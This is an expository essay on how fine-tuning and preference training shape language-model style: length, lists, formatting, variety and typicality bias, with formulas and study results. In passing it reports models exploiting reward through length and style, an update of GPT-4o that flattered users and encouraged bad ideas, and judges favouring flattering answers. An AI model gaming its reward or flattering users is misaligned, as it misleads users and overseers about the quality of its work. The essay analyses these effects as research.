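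The lineages differ in more than their number of teachers, so the gap between 62% and 38% doesn't show that learning from two teachers reduces variety more than learning from many. Think's examples contain long reasoning, while Instruct's leave it out and include calls to software functions. Instruct's SFT also started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model, and raised variety from 38% of the base level to 62%. This suggests that broader examples can partly undo the effect of narrow ones, but it doesn't show what the same examples would have done to the base model.

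Karouzos and colleagues often write that the loss of variety "co-varies" with the data. Their comparison supports that, but not the stronger claim in their abstract that the composition of the data determines the loss. Stopping the Think models from writing out their reasoning did not bring back the variety, so the reasoning format wasn't suppressing it when the models answered. A cleaner test of the number of teachers would be to fine-tune one base model several times on the same prompts, with answers from one, two or ten teachers. Since Think and Instruct finished with 38% and 34%, it also isn't clear that broader example answers lead to a more varied model after the later stages.

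A student can also inherit tendencies that are hard to see in the teacher's answers. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to lean toward one social group's survey answers, then had them answer 5,000 questions on mathematics, general knowledge or what ambiguous words refer to. Although these questions didn't ask for opinions, smaller models fine-tuned on the answers leaned the same way as their teachers. The study looked at opinions rather than style, but style is visible in every answer, so a student should inherit it at least as easily.

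### Whether fine-tuning exaggerates its data

If 70% of the example answers use lists, the model could learn to use lists 70% of the time or much more often. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested whether SFT reproduces the variety in its data. Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to one prompt are the same:

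C = p₁² + p₂² + …

If the data splits 70/30 between two options, its collision probability, the chance that two random samples match, is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. A model that learned a 90/10 split would have a collision probability of 0.82, about 1.4 times that of the data, so its output would have too little variety. A model that learned a 50/50 split would have too much variety, with a ratio of about 0.86.

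Fine-tuning on a small data set can raise or lower the ratio. Suppose the true split is 50/50, but by chance half of all small samples produce a model with a 70/30 split and the other half produce one with 30/70. The models average 50/50, but each has a collision probability of 0.58 instead of 0.5. But a model that starts out with more variety than the data may keep some of the excess if it is trained on only a few examples.

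Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models, already tuned as assistants, on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5 2B, started close to the human level, but training on a small number of examples raised its ratio on one survey to 2.22 before more data brought it back down. Beyond about 3,000 examples, every model's median ratio was within 10% of the human level on every survey. On programming problems, two models started with too much variety and two with too little, and fine-tuning moved all four toward the human level.

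SFT therefore moves a model's answers toward the variety of its examples and does not inherently narrow them. A few thousand answers from many people can preserve more variety than two million from two teachers. However, the figure of 3,000 comes from questions with a short list of possible answers, and matching the full range of human prose styles would probably take far more examples.

Liu and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They built training sets in which the share of answers from one group, such as Democrats rather than Republicans, ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and counted how often each model sided with that group. On questions whose content the training had covered, the models exaggerated the majority's share by 13 to 17 points on average after SFT.

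But the measurement counted only each model's most likely answer. If a model has learned a 70/30 split perfectly, it gives the majority's answer a probability of 70% on every question. That answer is always the most likely one, so the model is counted as choosing it 100% of the time and appears to exaggerate by 30 points. With majority shares of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, a perfect copy of the proportions would appear to exaggerate by 40, 30, 20 and 10 points, or 25 on average. Chance differences between questions would lower this average somewhat, but the measured 13 to 17 points are not evidence that SFT exaggerated the probabilities themselves.

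Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the models' full answer probabilities. The exaggeration shrank, most of all for SFT, but it did not disappear on average across their training methods. This second measure has a different problem, because it compares the model's answers with each group's actual answers, which were often similar. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choose "yes", and a model trained on data in which 70% of the answers are the Democratic majority's says "yes" with a probability of 70%. Although the model matches the proportions in its training data exactly, it is further from the Republicans than the Democrats are, so the measure scores it as agreeing 100% with the Democrats.

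The most likely answer still matters in practice because, at a temperature close to zero, a model will give the majority's answer almost every time.

Opinions may also be harder to generalise than style, because a group's opinion differs from question to question, whereas a bulleted list looks much the same on any subject. On questions the training had not covered, the models' leanings changed less with the mixture, and SFT mostly showed no exaggeration even by the first measure.

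Liu and colleagues also tested whether further training could remove a political leaning. They took eleven Llama models, ranging from always siding with Republicans to nearly always siding with Democrats, and fine-tuned them on a second mixture. Whatever the starting point, a mixture with between 40% and 60% Democratic answers was enough to balance the model. DPO on a balanced mixture left the models close to where they had started. If style behaves the same way, a new set of example answers can largely replace the style of an earlier set, while the result of preference training depends much more on the style the model already has.

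## How rewards come to favour a style

A reward scores what the model writes but doesn't give it a style to copy, as an example answer does. Rewards can therefore make a style more common only if the model already writes in that style occasionally and scores higher when it does.

Rewards come to favour a style in three ways. Developers can write a reward that scores how well an answer matches a style they want. Raters who compare answers for general quality may like a style and choose answers that use it. And a reward model can learn to treat a style as a shortcut for quality and score it higher than people would. A more accurate reward model would correct this shortcut, but it would still favour lists if raters really like them.

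### Rewards written for a style

An early experiment in training a language model on human comparisons was about style. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained OpenAI's 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue passages from books in one of two styles. Paid labelers read a passage with four short continuations and picked the most "positive and happy" one for the first style or the most "vividly descriptive" one for the second. These choices were the preference data for RLHF.

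After training on 5,000 comparisons, the model wrote continuations that labelers preferred to the original model's 88% of the time for positive feeling and 86% of the time for description. Training on 20,000 comparisons gave no better results. The labels were noisy. On the sentiment task, the researchers picked the same continuation as the labelers only 38% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

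In one sample, three visitors walk up to the counter of a police station. The original model continued with three different lines of dialogue, while the constable smiles in all three of the trained model's continuations. The labelers judged only the style, so Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Language models now do much of this scoring. Lambert describes the use of rubrics, which are lists of criteria that usually apply to a single prompt. A second language model, the judge, scores the answer on each criterion. A simple way to turn the scores into a reward is a weighted average:

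r = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here s₁ is the score on the first criterion and w₁ is its weight. Suppose the prompt asks for a letter of condolence, and the rubric gives a weight of 1 to naming the dead person and 2 to a warm, plain tone. A letter in bullet points that meets only the first criterion gets a third of the full reward. The second criterion rewards a style as directly as the labelers did in 2019.

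Developers can also train a model to write the rubrics. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model reads a conversation and writes a rubric for a supportive reply, including the weight of each kind of support. It earns a reward when its rubric gives a higher score to the reply that people preferred.

A rubric can reward a style by accident. An item such as "the answer is well organised" doesn't mention headers, but a judge may pass answers with headers more often. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, list "linguistic reward hacking" among the problems that arise because rubrics are written in ordinary language. *Writer-R1* (2026) trains models on open-ended writing with rubrics that separate required properties from optional stylistic choices, so that answers with different structures and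 wording can meet the same criteria.

Developers reward a model's character in similar ways. In the 2026 lecture *An Introduction to Character Training*, Lambert quotes Amanda Askell of Anthropic describing the process. Developers write down the traits they want. The model then invents requests that might bring out a trait, answers them, and ranks its answers by how well they fit the trait. Developers use these rankings in place of human comparisons.

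The lecture also describes Open Character Training, a 2025 project that Lambert worked on. It used written lists of traits, DPO on preference pairs, and supervised fine-tuning on text in which the model reflects on itself. The project produced sarcastic, caring, casual, poetic and other versions of one Llama model. All of them declined to say where to buy steroids, each in its own style.

A persona can also come from a prompt alone, such as "Acting as a burnt out employee". But models with only a persona prompt dropped the style more easily than the fine-tuned ones when users told them to break character.

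Developers can also use prompts to create preference pairs. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a study of answer length, used one data set made with a method called RLCD. In this method, a model answers each request under different instructions, such as "generate unhelpful outputs", and the answer to the worse instruction is automatically labelled as rejected. If the instructions described a persona instead, the answer in the persona's style would be preferred in every pair. OpenAI's reward for a "Nerdy" personality, which a later section covers, is another case in which developers chose the style themselves.

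### Raters who like a style

Raters can reward a style that nobody asked for. Ziegler and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 comparisons. They told the raters to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but gave no instruction about copying. The resulting models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles.

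Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and 55 of the 60 summaries that the researchers checked were accurate. The labelers also preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones, in 96% of comparisons for Reddit posts and 84% for news. The researchers suspected that some labelers were looking mainly for copying because it is quick to check.

Ordinary users can have the same effect. Lambert recounts that in April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o tuned on users' thumbs-up ratings. The model began to flatter users and encourage bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

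Raters seem most often to favour length and formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) compared preferred and rejected answers in several data sets. In users' votes on Arena, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. Users also tended to choose answers with bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an agreeable opening. The answers differed in content too, so these figures can't show that users chose them because of these features. Raters may also like particular words, or prefer text to which a base model assigns a high probability. The next section discusses this last tendency, called typicality bias.

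The preferences are often stronger when the judge is a language model. In GPT-4's comparisons for AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests, the answers it preferred averaged 325 words and those it rejected averaged 239. Unlike human raters, GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links.

To separate format from content, Zhang and colleagues took answers that used a given format and removed only the format. For each format, they gave seven automatic judges 200 pairs of answers, each pair containing the original and the version without the format. The table shows how often four of the judges chose the version with the format, counting a tie as half. A judge with no preference would score 50%.

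| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Zephyr Beta | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 72.0% |

ArmoRM, a reward model that combines separate scores for several qualities, had almost no preference for lists but a very strong one for bold text. Zephyr was trained on UltraFeedback, a data set in which GPT-4 scored answers separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. Formatting preferences were weaker in that data set than in the others. Asking a judge to score specific qualities may therefore reduce the effect of its formatting preferences.

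Model judges label much of the preference data that developers use. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a popular set of about 82,000 pairs. Scores from ArmoRM, a reward model, determined the labels for 73% of the pairs, GPT-4 labeled 10%, and people labeled 17%. A reward model trained on this set mostly learns to imitate ArmoRM, including any of its preferences that people don't share.

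### Reward models that learn a shortcut

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested for shortcuts by comparing automatic judges with people. They studied five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature they collected 100 questions and made counterfactual pairs by the double rewriting described earlier, with GPT-4o writing the answers. Four reward models and three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose between the two versions. Three people also judged each pair by majority vote.

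The automatic judges chose the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier one in 60.1%. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. The average correlation between a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model, so on average people slightly disfavoured the features and the reward model favoured them.

All four reward models had learned from the Skywork data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one of the two answers had a list, the label favoured that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. The rise from 65.5% in the training data to 89.5% in the test pairs looks like exaggeration, but an accurate reward model could produce it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 65.5% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of

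ln(0.655 / 0.345) ≈ 0.64

If a reward model gives every list a bonus of 0.64 and the answers in each test pair are otherwise identical, the answer with the list will score higher in 100% of the pairs, even though the bonus matches the training data exactly.

Comparing the reward models with people on the same pairs is more informative. They agreed most on structure. The models' choices differed from the human majority in only about 13% to 15% of pairs, and people chose the structured answer about as often as the models did. For vagueness and jargon, they disagreed on more than 50% of pairs. The evidence for a shortcut is therefore strong for vagueness and jargon but weak for lists.

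The reward models chose flattering answers no more often than people did, but they disagreed with people on about 41% of the pairs because they chose flattery in different pairs. The language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about half for people.

Most of the labels in the Skywork data came from ArmoRM, although Bharadwaj and colleagues call the 65.5% a human preference. *From Lists to Emojis* tested ArmoRM and found no preference for lists when the content stayed the same. If that also holds for the Skywork answers, those with lists often won because of something else in them that ArmoRM scored highly. About half of the pairs that ArmoRM labelled are mathematics problems, where a numbered list may be a sign of careful working. In that case, a reward model that gives credit for the list itself has learned a shortcut, even if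 people also like lists.

Reward models can learn to favour a tone in the same way. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on questions with known answers. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. All five also preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same wrong answer with it.

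The same study tested whether reward models prefer the writing of particular language models. The researchers measured how likely each of 4,800 answers was under one language model compared with the other nine in a panel. Rewards correlated only weakly with this measure, at about 0.1 on average, although for some models the correlation reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction. The researchers roughly estimate that a single model's style accounts for at most 16% of the variation in how a reward model ranks answers.

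### A controlled test with lists and bold text

Zhang and colleagues tested how much biased data it takes to create a preference for a format. They took pairs from UltraFeedback, deleted those that contained the format, and added a small number in which the preferred answer had the format and the rejected answer was the same text without it. The table shows how often the resulting reward models chose the version with the format in the test pairs.

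| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Lists | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The 0.70% amounts to about 500 pairs at most. These pairs differ only in format, so the reward model can fit them only by giving the format a bonus. So few are enough, probably because no other pairs in the data affect that bonus.

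Zhang and colleagues conclude that deleting examples doesn't remove the bias, because the reward model with no added pairs still preferred bold text 57.5% of the time. This evidence is thin, because with 200 test pairs the standard error is about 3.5 points, which makes 57.5% barely distinguishable from 50%. The preference for lists was already at 51%. In another run, which deleted every pair with either format, the reward model preferred bold text 49.0% of the time and lists 52.5%. But the deletion removed 57% of the data and made the reward model worse at judging answers in general.

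The language model trained with the filtered reward model still used more formatting than before. A tuned Llama 3 8B wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts. The reward model picked the best and worst answer to each prompt, and the language model was trained on these with DPO. Bold text and lists became more common whether or not the reward model had been trained on the added pairs. One possible reason is that Llama's better answers also tended to have more formatting, so DPO reinforced both.

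A single round of DPO uses answers that the model wrote before training. Repeating DPO for several rounds, with new answers each time, increased the formatting further. After one round on 20,000 pairs, the model used about as much formatting as a model trained once on 60,000 pairs, and later rounds added more. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that also scores new answers throughout training, produced more formatting than a single round of DPO too. With each round, more of the answers contain the format, and the reward model keeps giving those answers a bonus.

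### Why format is easier to change than quality

Zhang and colleagues attribute this amplification to the fact that a model can change its format more easily than it can improve its content. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a model's answers have some feature with probability p, and answers with the feature score higher by an average of Δ. If a single internal score controls p, reinforcement learning initially pushes that score up by an amount proportional to

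p(1 − p) × Δ

The push is small when p is close to zero, because the model rarely produces the feature and so rarely receives the reward. Suppose a model uses lists in 40% of its answers to a hard question, and a list adds 0.5 to the reward. The push toward lists is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12. A correct solution adds 5, ten times as much, but the model produces one in only 0.1% of its answers. The push toward correct solutions is 0.001 × 0.999 × 5 ≈ 0.005, which is 24 times weaker.

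The same format also works for many prompts. A model can open with a list whether the question is about chemistry, taxes or travel, so the training updates from all these prompts reinforce the same habit. Correcting a mistake about chemistry, by contrast, does little for answers about taxes. Also, a few tokens at the start of an answer can settle its format, while a correct argument depends on many later choices.

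The experiments mostly fit this explanation. In the 2019 experiments, 5,000 comparisons were enough for the two styles, but summaries kept improving up to 60,000 on the standard measure of overlap with a human-written summary. *Autorubric* (2026), which tests rubric-based scoring, includes a small exploratory run of 50 reinforcement learning steps with a model judge. The model improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, and still failed some about content and facts. When a different judge scored new answers, the overall improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

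### Length

Researchers have studied length for longer than any other feature of style. Singhal and colleagues trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preference data and compared them before and after reinforcement learning. The labels in WebGPT came from human labelers, those in Stack came from upvotes on Stack Exchange, and those in RLCD came from the prompts used to produce the answers.

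| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the rise in reward not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

To calculate the last row, the researchers grouped answers by length into bands of 20 tokens and measured how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT it barely rose, so nearly all of the improvement came from longer answers.

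Longer answers were preferred in only 55.7% of pairs, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues followed the reward models through training and found that, for most pairs, the two answers' scores stayed nearly equal. Where the scores differed widely, the longer answer usually had the higher one, even when the shorter answer was labelled as better. The reward models seem to have learned mostly from a minority of easy examples in which the longer answer won. On WebGPT, the finished reward model agreed with the labels 61.5% of the time, not much better than always choosing the longer answer.

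The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

r = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The reward is highest when the answer is exactly L tokens long, with L set to 156 for WebGPT. Language models acting as raters preferred the resulting model's answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a model trained with the usual reward model. On the other two data sets, the length formula did slightly better than the reward model.

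The simulated raters may also have preferred longer answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. The model trained with the length formula averaged only 118 tokens per answer on WebGPT. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the original model gave an average of 141 tokens, but these answers won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out padding and repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to write more. They accept that rewarding length can be legitimate, because a longer answer may contain more information.

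Developers have since built preference data to counter the bias towards long answers, and some reward models now favour short ones. Fein and colleagues gave five reward models school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a wordy correct answer. The concise answers averaged 171 words and the wordy ones 477. An older reward model was no better than chance at choosing the concise correct answer over the wrong one, but usually chose the correct answer when it was wordy. Several newer models penalised wordiness so much that they sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over a wordy correct one.

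When the five reward models scored 64 answers to the same prompt, the correlation between reward and length averaged 0.10 in absolute value. This is far below the 2023 correlations of 0.55 to 0.72, although the prompts and the method of calculating the correlation were different.

Training can still make answers much longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), reinforcement learning with a common algorithm called GRPO doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that adjusts the reward for length kept the average at 1,178 tokens while raising the model's score from 77.2 to 92.8, so the extra length was evidently not needed for a large improvement. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, still ranks exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common way models raise their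 reward without doing better work.

The use of language models as judges is one reason for this. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, length was among the features on which these judges differed most from people. *Autorubric* reports a test in which a judge recognised 70% of the answers labelled too brief but only 14% of those labelled too wordy, though the labels also came from a language model. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 preferred long answers even when they were wrong.

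### Is a liking for structure a bias?

Many readers find lists easy to scan, so a reward that favours lists may be working as intended. The best evidence on structure supports this view, since people and reward models mostly chose the same answers when the content was nearly identical. But the test used single-sentence questions from Arena, many of which may be well suited to a list, and the raters were crowdworkers doing a task meant to take three or four minutes.

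A fairer test would vary the request and check whether the reward model's bonus for lists changes with people's choices. People who like numbered steps in a recipe may not want them in a letter of condolence or an argument about free will. If people's choices differ across the three but the bonus stays the same, the model has learned a shortcut rather than their preference.

Researchers could also test whether raters put format ahead of content, as Fein and colleagues did for length, by pairing a correct answer in prose with a wrong answer in a list. A rater who likes lists should still reject the wrong answer after noticing the mistake. Zhang and colleagues describe cases in which GPT-4 chose the answer with worse content because it had bold text, but they don't measure how often this happens.

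It would also help to measure what readers learn. If people answer questions about a text faster or more accurately after reading it as a list, the list is useful. If they choose the list but learn no more from it, they have a real preference for its appearance. A reward model could reproduce that preference accurately, and developers would have to decide whether to reward it.

A model can overuse a style even when raters really do prefer it, because algorithms can amplify that preference, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Comparisons of two answers can also fail to reveal the overuse. A person might choose the list in each of a hundred separate pairs and still dislike a model that answers everything with a list. To detect this, researchers would need to have people use models that write lists at different rates for several weeks, then ask which one they would keep.

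## How reward and prior probability combine

After training with a KL penalty, how often a model uses a style depends on both the style's reward and its probability before that training. If the model reaches the best possible score on the training objective, a short formula gives the style's new probability exactly.

### The formula for one answer

The objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this objective comes from control theory, and Ziegler and colleagues helped bring it to language models.

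Take two answers to the same prompt, A and B, and suppose that training moves a tiny amount of probability, ε, from B to A. The average reward changes by

ε × (r_A − r_B)

and the penalty changes by

ε × β × [ln(π_A / ref_A) − ln(π_B / ref_B)]

where π_A is the probability of A under the trained model and ref_A is its probability under the reference model. If the gain in reward is larger than the added penalty, the move improves the objective. At the optimum no move in either direction can improve it, so the two amounts must be equal for every pair of answers. Setting them equal, dividing by β and taking the exponential gives

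π_A / π_B = (ref_A / ref_B) × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

This holds for every pair, so the new probability of any answer y is

π(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a short proof that this is the only maximum.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that DPO uses the same relation in reverse. At the optimum, the difference in reward between two answers equals β × [ln(π_A / ref_A) − ln(π_B / ref_B)]. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the chance that raters prefer A, using only the probabilities that the two models assign to the answers. DPO adjusts the trained model until these chances fit the labels, so in theory it has the same optimum as training with a reward model.

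### From answers to styles

A style covers many answers, and its probability is the sum of theirs. Suppose that lists and prose are equally good in every other respect, and that an answer written as a list always scores Δ more than it would as prose. The factor exp(Δ/β) then applies to every list, and so to the whole style:

new odds = old odds × exp(Δ / β)

The odds of a style are its probability divided by the probability of its absence. An advantage of 0.3 with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds by exp(3), or about 20. A style with a prior probability of 20% has odds of 0.25, which rise to about 5, or a probability of 83%. A style with a prior probability of 2% has odds of about 0.02, which rise to 0.41, or a probability of 29%. The table shows the results for the same advantage at three strengths of the penalty.

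| β | Odds multiplied by | A style that starts at 20% | A style that starts at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 40% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 83% | 29% |
| 0.05 | 403 | 99% | 89% |

The effects of frequency and reward multiply. At a penalty weight of β = 0.1, the same reward makes the common style dominant but leaves the rare one in the minority. At β = 0.05, it makes either style dominant, because the reward outweighs the difference in frequency when the penalty is weak. A rare style can therefore become dominant unless the penalty is fairly strong or the reward advantage is small.

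The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, since multiplying both by ten leaves the optimum unchanged. Rewards from a Bradley-Terry model have a natural scale, because a difference in score is the logarithm of the odds that raters choose one answer over the other. For example, the 65.5% win rate of lists in the Skywork data corresponds to odds of 1.9. At β = 1, training to the optimum would multiply the odds of lists by 1.9. At β = 0.1, it would multiply them by 1.9 to the tenth power, about 600, and raise lists from 20% of answers to 99%, even if no rater thinks lists should be that common.

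The old odds are specific to the prompt. If a user asks for plain prose, the probability of a list may start at 2%, but training with a reward model that still scores lists 0.3 higher would raise it to 29% at β = 0.1. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports an effect of this kind, in which training models toward one of two opposed behaviours made them worse at following requests for the other.

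One style rarely has a constant advantage over another. When rewards vary, the weight of a style depends on the average of exp(r/β) over its answers, and the best answers dominate that average. Suppose β is 0.1 and prose always earns 0.5, while half the lists earn 0.7 and the other half 0.2. Lists average only 0.45, yet their odds relative to prose rise almost fourfold, because the optimal policy gives much more probability to the good lists and almost none to the bad ones.

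Rewards for correct answers are an important case. Suppose a model solves sums like the one about 17 boxes of 24 eggs by writing code 20% of the time and in words 80% of the time. The code is right in 80% of cases and the words in 40%, and only right answers earn a reward of 1. With a weak penalty, the optimal model gives almost no wrong answers, but its odds of writing code only double, which raises the share of answers in code from 20% to 33%. Weakening the penalty further barely changes that share.

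This assumes that the model can learn which of its answers are wrong. If it can learn only to choose between code and words, the result depends on their average rewards, 0.8 for code and 0.4 for words. At β = 0.1, the odds of code rise by a factor of exp(4), about 55, and its probability reaches 93%. Real training probably produces a figure between 33% and 93%, since a model can change its format more easily than it can stop making mistakes.

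### Small differences and ties

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, used the formula to explain why models trained with rewards often lose variety. They argue that mode collapse, in which a model's answers concentrate on a few of the many acceptable ones, can be the correct solution to the problem that developers set. Researchers have often blamed it instead on poor exploration or a badly chosen penalty.

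They first observe that small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, the higher-reward answer becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. At that setting, even a slightly higher reward for bold text, if the reward model gives it consistently, would put bold text in practically every answer.

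When a rarer answer has the higher reward, β decides which one wins. Setting the two probabilities equal in the formula gives the tipping point:

β = (difference in reward) / (difference in log-probability under the reference model)

In one simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, an answer with a reward of 0.75 was initially about 6.7 times as likely as one with a reward of 1. The rewards differ by 0.25 and the log-probabilities by 1.9, so the two answers should be equally likely when β is about 0.25 / 1.9, or 0.13. In the simulation, the initially more common answer was still more likely at β = 0.15, and the better-rewarded one was more likely at β = 0.10.

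When two styles earn equal rewards, the factor multiplying their original ratio is exp(0), which is 1 for any β, so the ratio stays the same. If prose is originally four times as common as lists and both earn the same reward, prose is still four times as common at the optimum. Weakening the penalty therefore does not help a rare style that earns no more than a common one.

GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a kind of collapse, because they want every high-reward answer to end up with a high probability. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which collapse means that training has reduced the effective number of different correct solutions:

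N = exp(−Σ q ln q)

Here q is the share of each solution among the correct answers. If the split is 80% to 20% both before and after training, N stays at 1.65, so there is no collapse. This definition is more useful for tracing the origin of a style because it separates the reward's effect from any imbalance that existed before training.

### A reward for likely text

Ties may be uncommon if raters themselves prefer familiar writing. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) calls this tendency typicality bias and connects it with older findings in psychology. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, for example, and to judge text that is easy to read as truer and better. The paper measures how typical an answer is by its log-probability under a base model, and adds this to the reward:

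r(y) = r_true(y) + α × ln ref(y)

The term r_true(y) is the answer's real quality, and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π(y) ∝ ref(y) × exp(r_true(y) / β) × exp((α / β) × ln ref(y))

The last factor is the same as ref(y) raised to the power α/β, so

π(y) ∝ ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y) / β)

The reference model's probabilities now have an exponent above 1, so common answers gain probability relative to rarer ones even when they are equally good. If α equals β, the exponent is 2. Three equally good answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% then have weights of 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which rescale to about 66%, 24% and 11%. The effective number of answers falls from 2.8 to 2.3. With an exponent of 5, the most common answer would have a probability of 92%.

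Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 also squares probabilities, but one token at a time. The exponent from typicality bias applies to whole answers, so it favours formulaic styles, which spread their probability over fewer versions. Suppose a model writes half its openings in a stock style with 10 equally likely versions, and the other half in a freer style with 100. Each stock opening has a probability of 5% and each free one 0.5%. An exponent of 2 raises the stock style's share from 50% to 91%.

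Skobelev and colleagues point out that a reward model which reproduced the raters' preferences perfectly would reproduce this one too, so neither better reward models nor more preference data would solve the problem.

The main evidence for typicality bias comes from HelpSteer, a data set with separate ratings for the correctness and overall helpfulness of each answer. *Verbalized Sampling* compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and found that the answer with the higher average log-probability per token also tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with that of GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Each one-standard-deviation increase in the log-probability difference raised an answer's odds of being rated more helpful by 42% to 47%. Using all 28,283 pairs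 and adjusting for correctness gave lower estimates, 0.46 and 0.49.

The researchers also gave five base models pairs of answers from four preference data sets. The models assigned a higher probability to the preferred answer in about 52% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence, because the pairs were not matched on correctness, and good answers may be more probable than bad ones.

Even the matched pairs may differ in quality, because one of two equally correct answers can be clearer or more complete, and clear writing may also be easier to predict. Length could also explain part of the effect. Raters often prefer longer answers, and longer answers may have higher averages because later tokens, with more text before them, are often easier to predict. The regression had no term for length.

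The estimates of α also need rescaling before they go into the exponent. The α in the formula multiplies the log-probability of a whole answer, while the researchers estimated it from the average per token. If every answer has 200 tokens, an α of 0.57 per unit of the average equals 0.57 / 200, or about 0.003, per unit of the total. With β = 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.03, whereas using 0.57 directly would give 6.7.

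An exponent of 1.03 can still have a visible effect on long answers, because their total probabilities differ enormously. If two 200-token answers differ in log-probability by 0.1 per token, they differ by 20 in total, and the extra 0.03 in the exponent makes the ratio of the more likely answer's probability to the other's about 1.8 times as large. This calculation assumes that the reward in training has the same scale as the HelpSteer estimate, which came from predicting which answer had the higher rating. It also assumes that the reference model is the base model, whereas developers usually start preference training from a model that has already been through SFT. The test supports the existence of typicality bias, but it doesn't show how much of the lost variety in any real model comes from it.

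### Does training pass on a taste for predictable text?

If preference data reward predictable writing, a model trained on them might also rate such writing higher when it judges other texts. Since model judges now label much of the preference data, this bias could grow from one generation of models to the next. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this with two open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at each stage of their training.

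Each version of the models wrote very short stories for ten prompts. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how improbable each story was, per token, under the other family's base model. The table shows how this measure changed relative to stories from each family's own base model.

| Family | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | −9.2% | −7.0% |
| Zephyr | −24.9% | −24.0% |

The stories became more predictable during SFT, before the models had seen any preference data, and DPO did not increase predictability further by this measure. Typicality bias in preference data is therefore unlikely to have been the main cause in these two families. DPO did continue to raise the probability that each family's own fully trained model assigned to the stories, so it changed the writing in some way that did not show up in the other family's base model scores.

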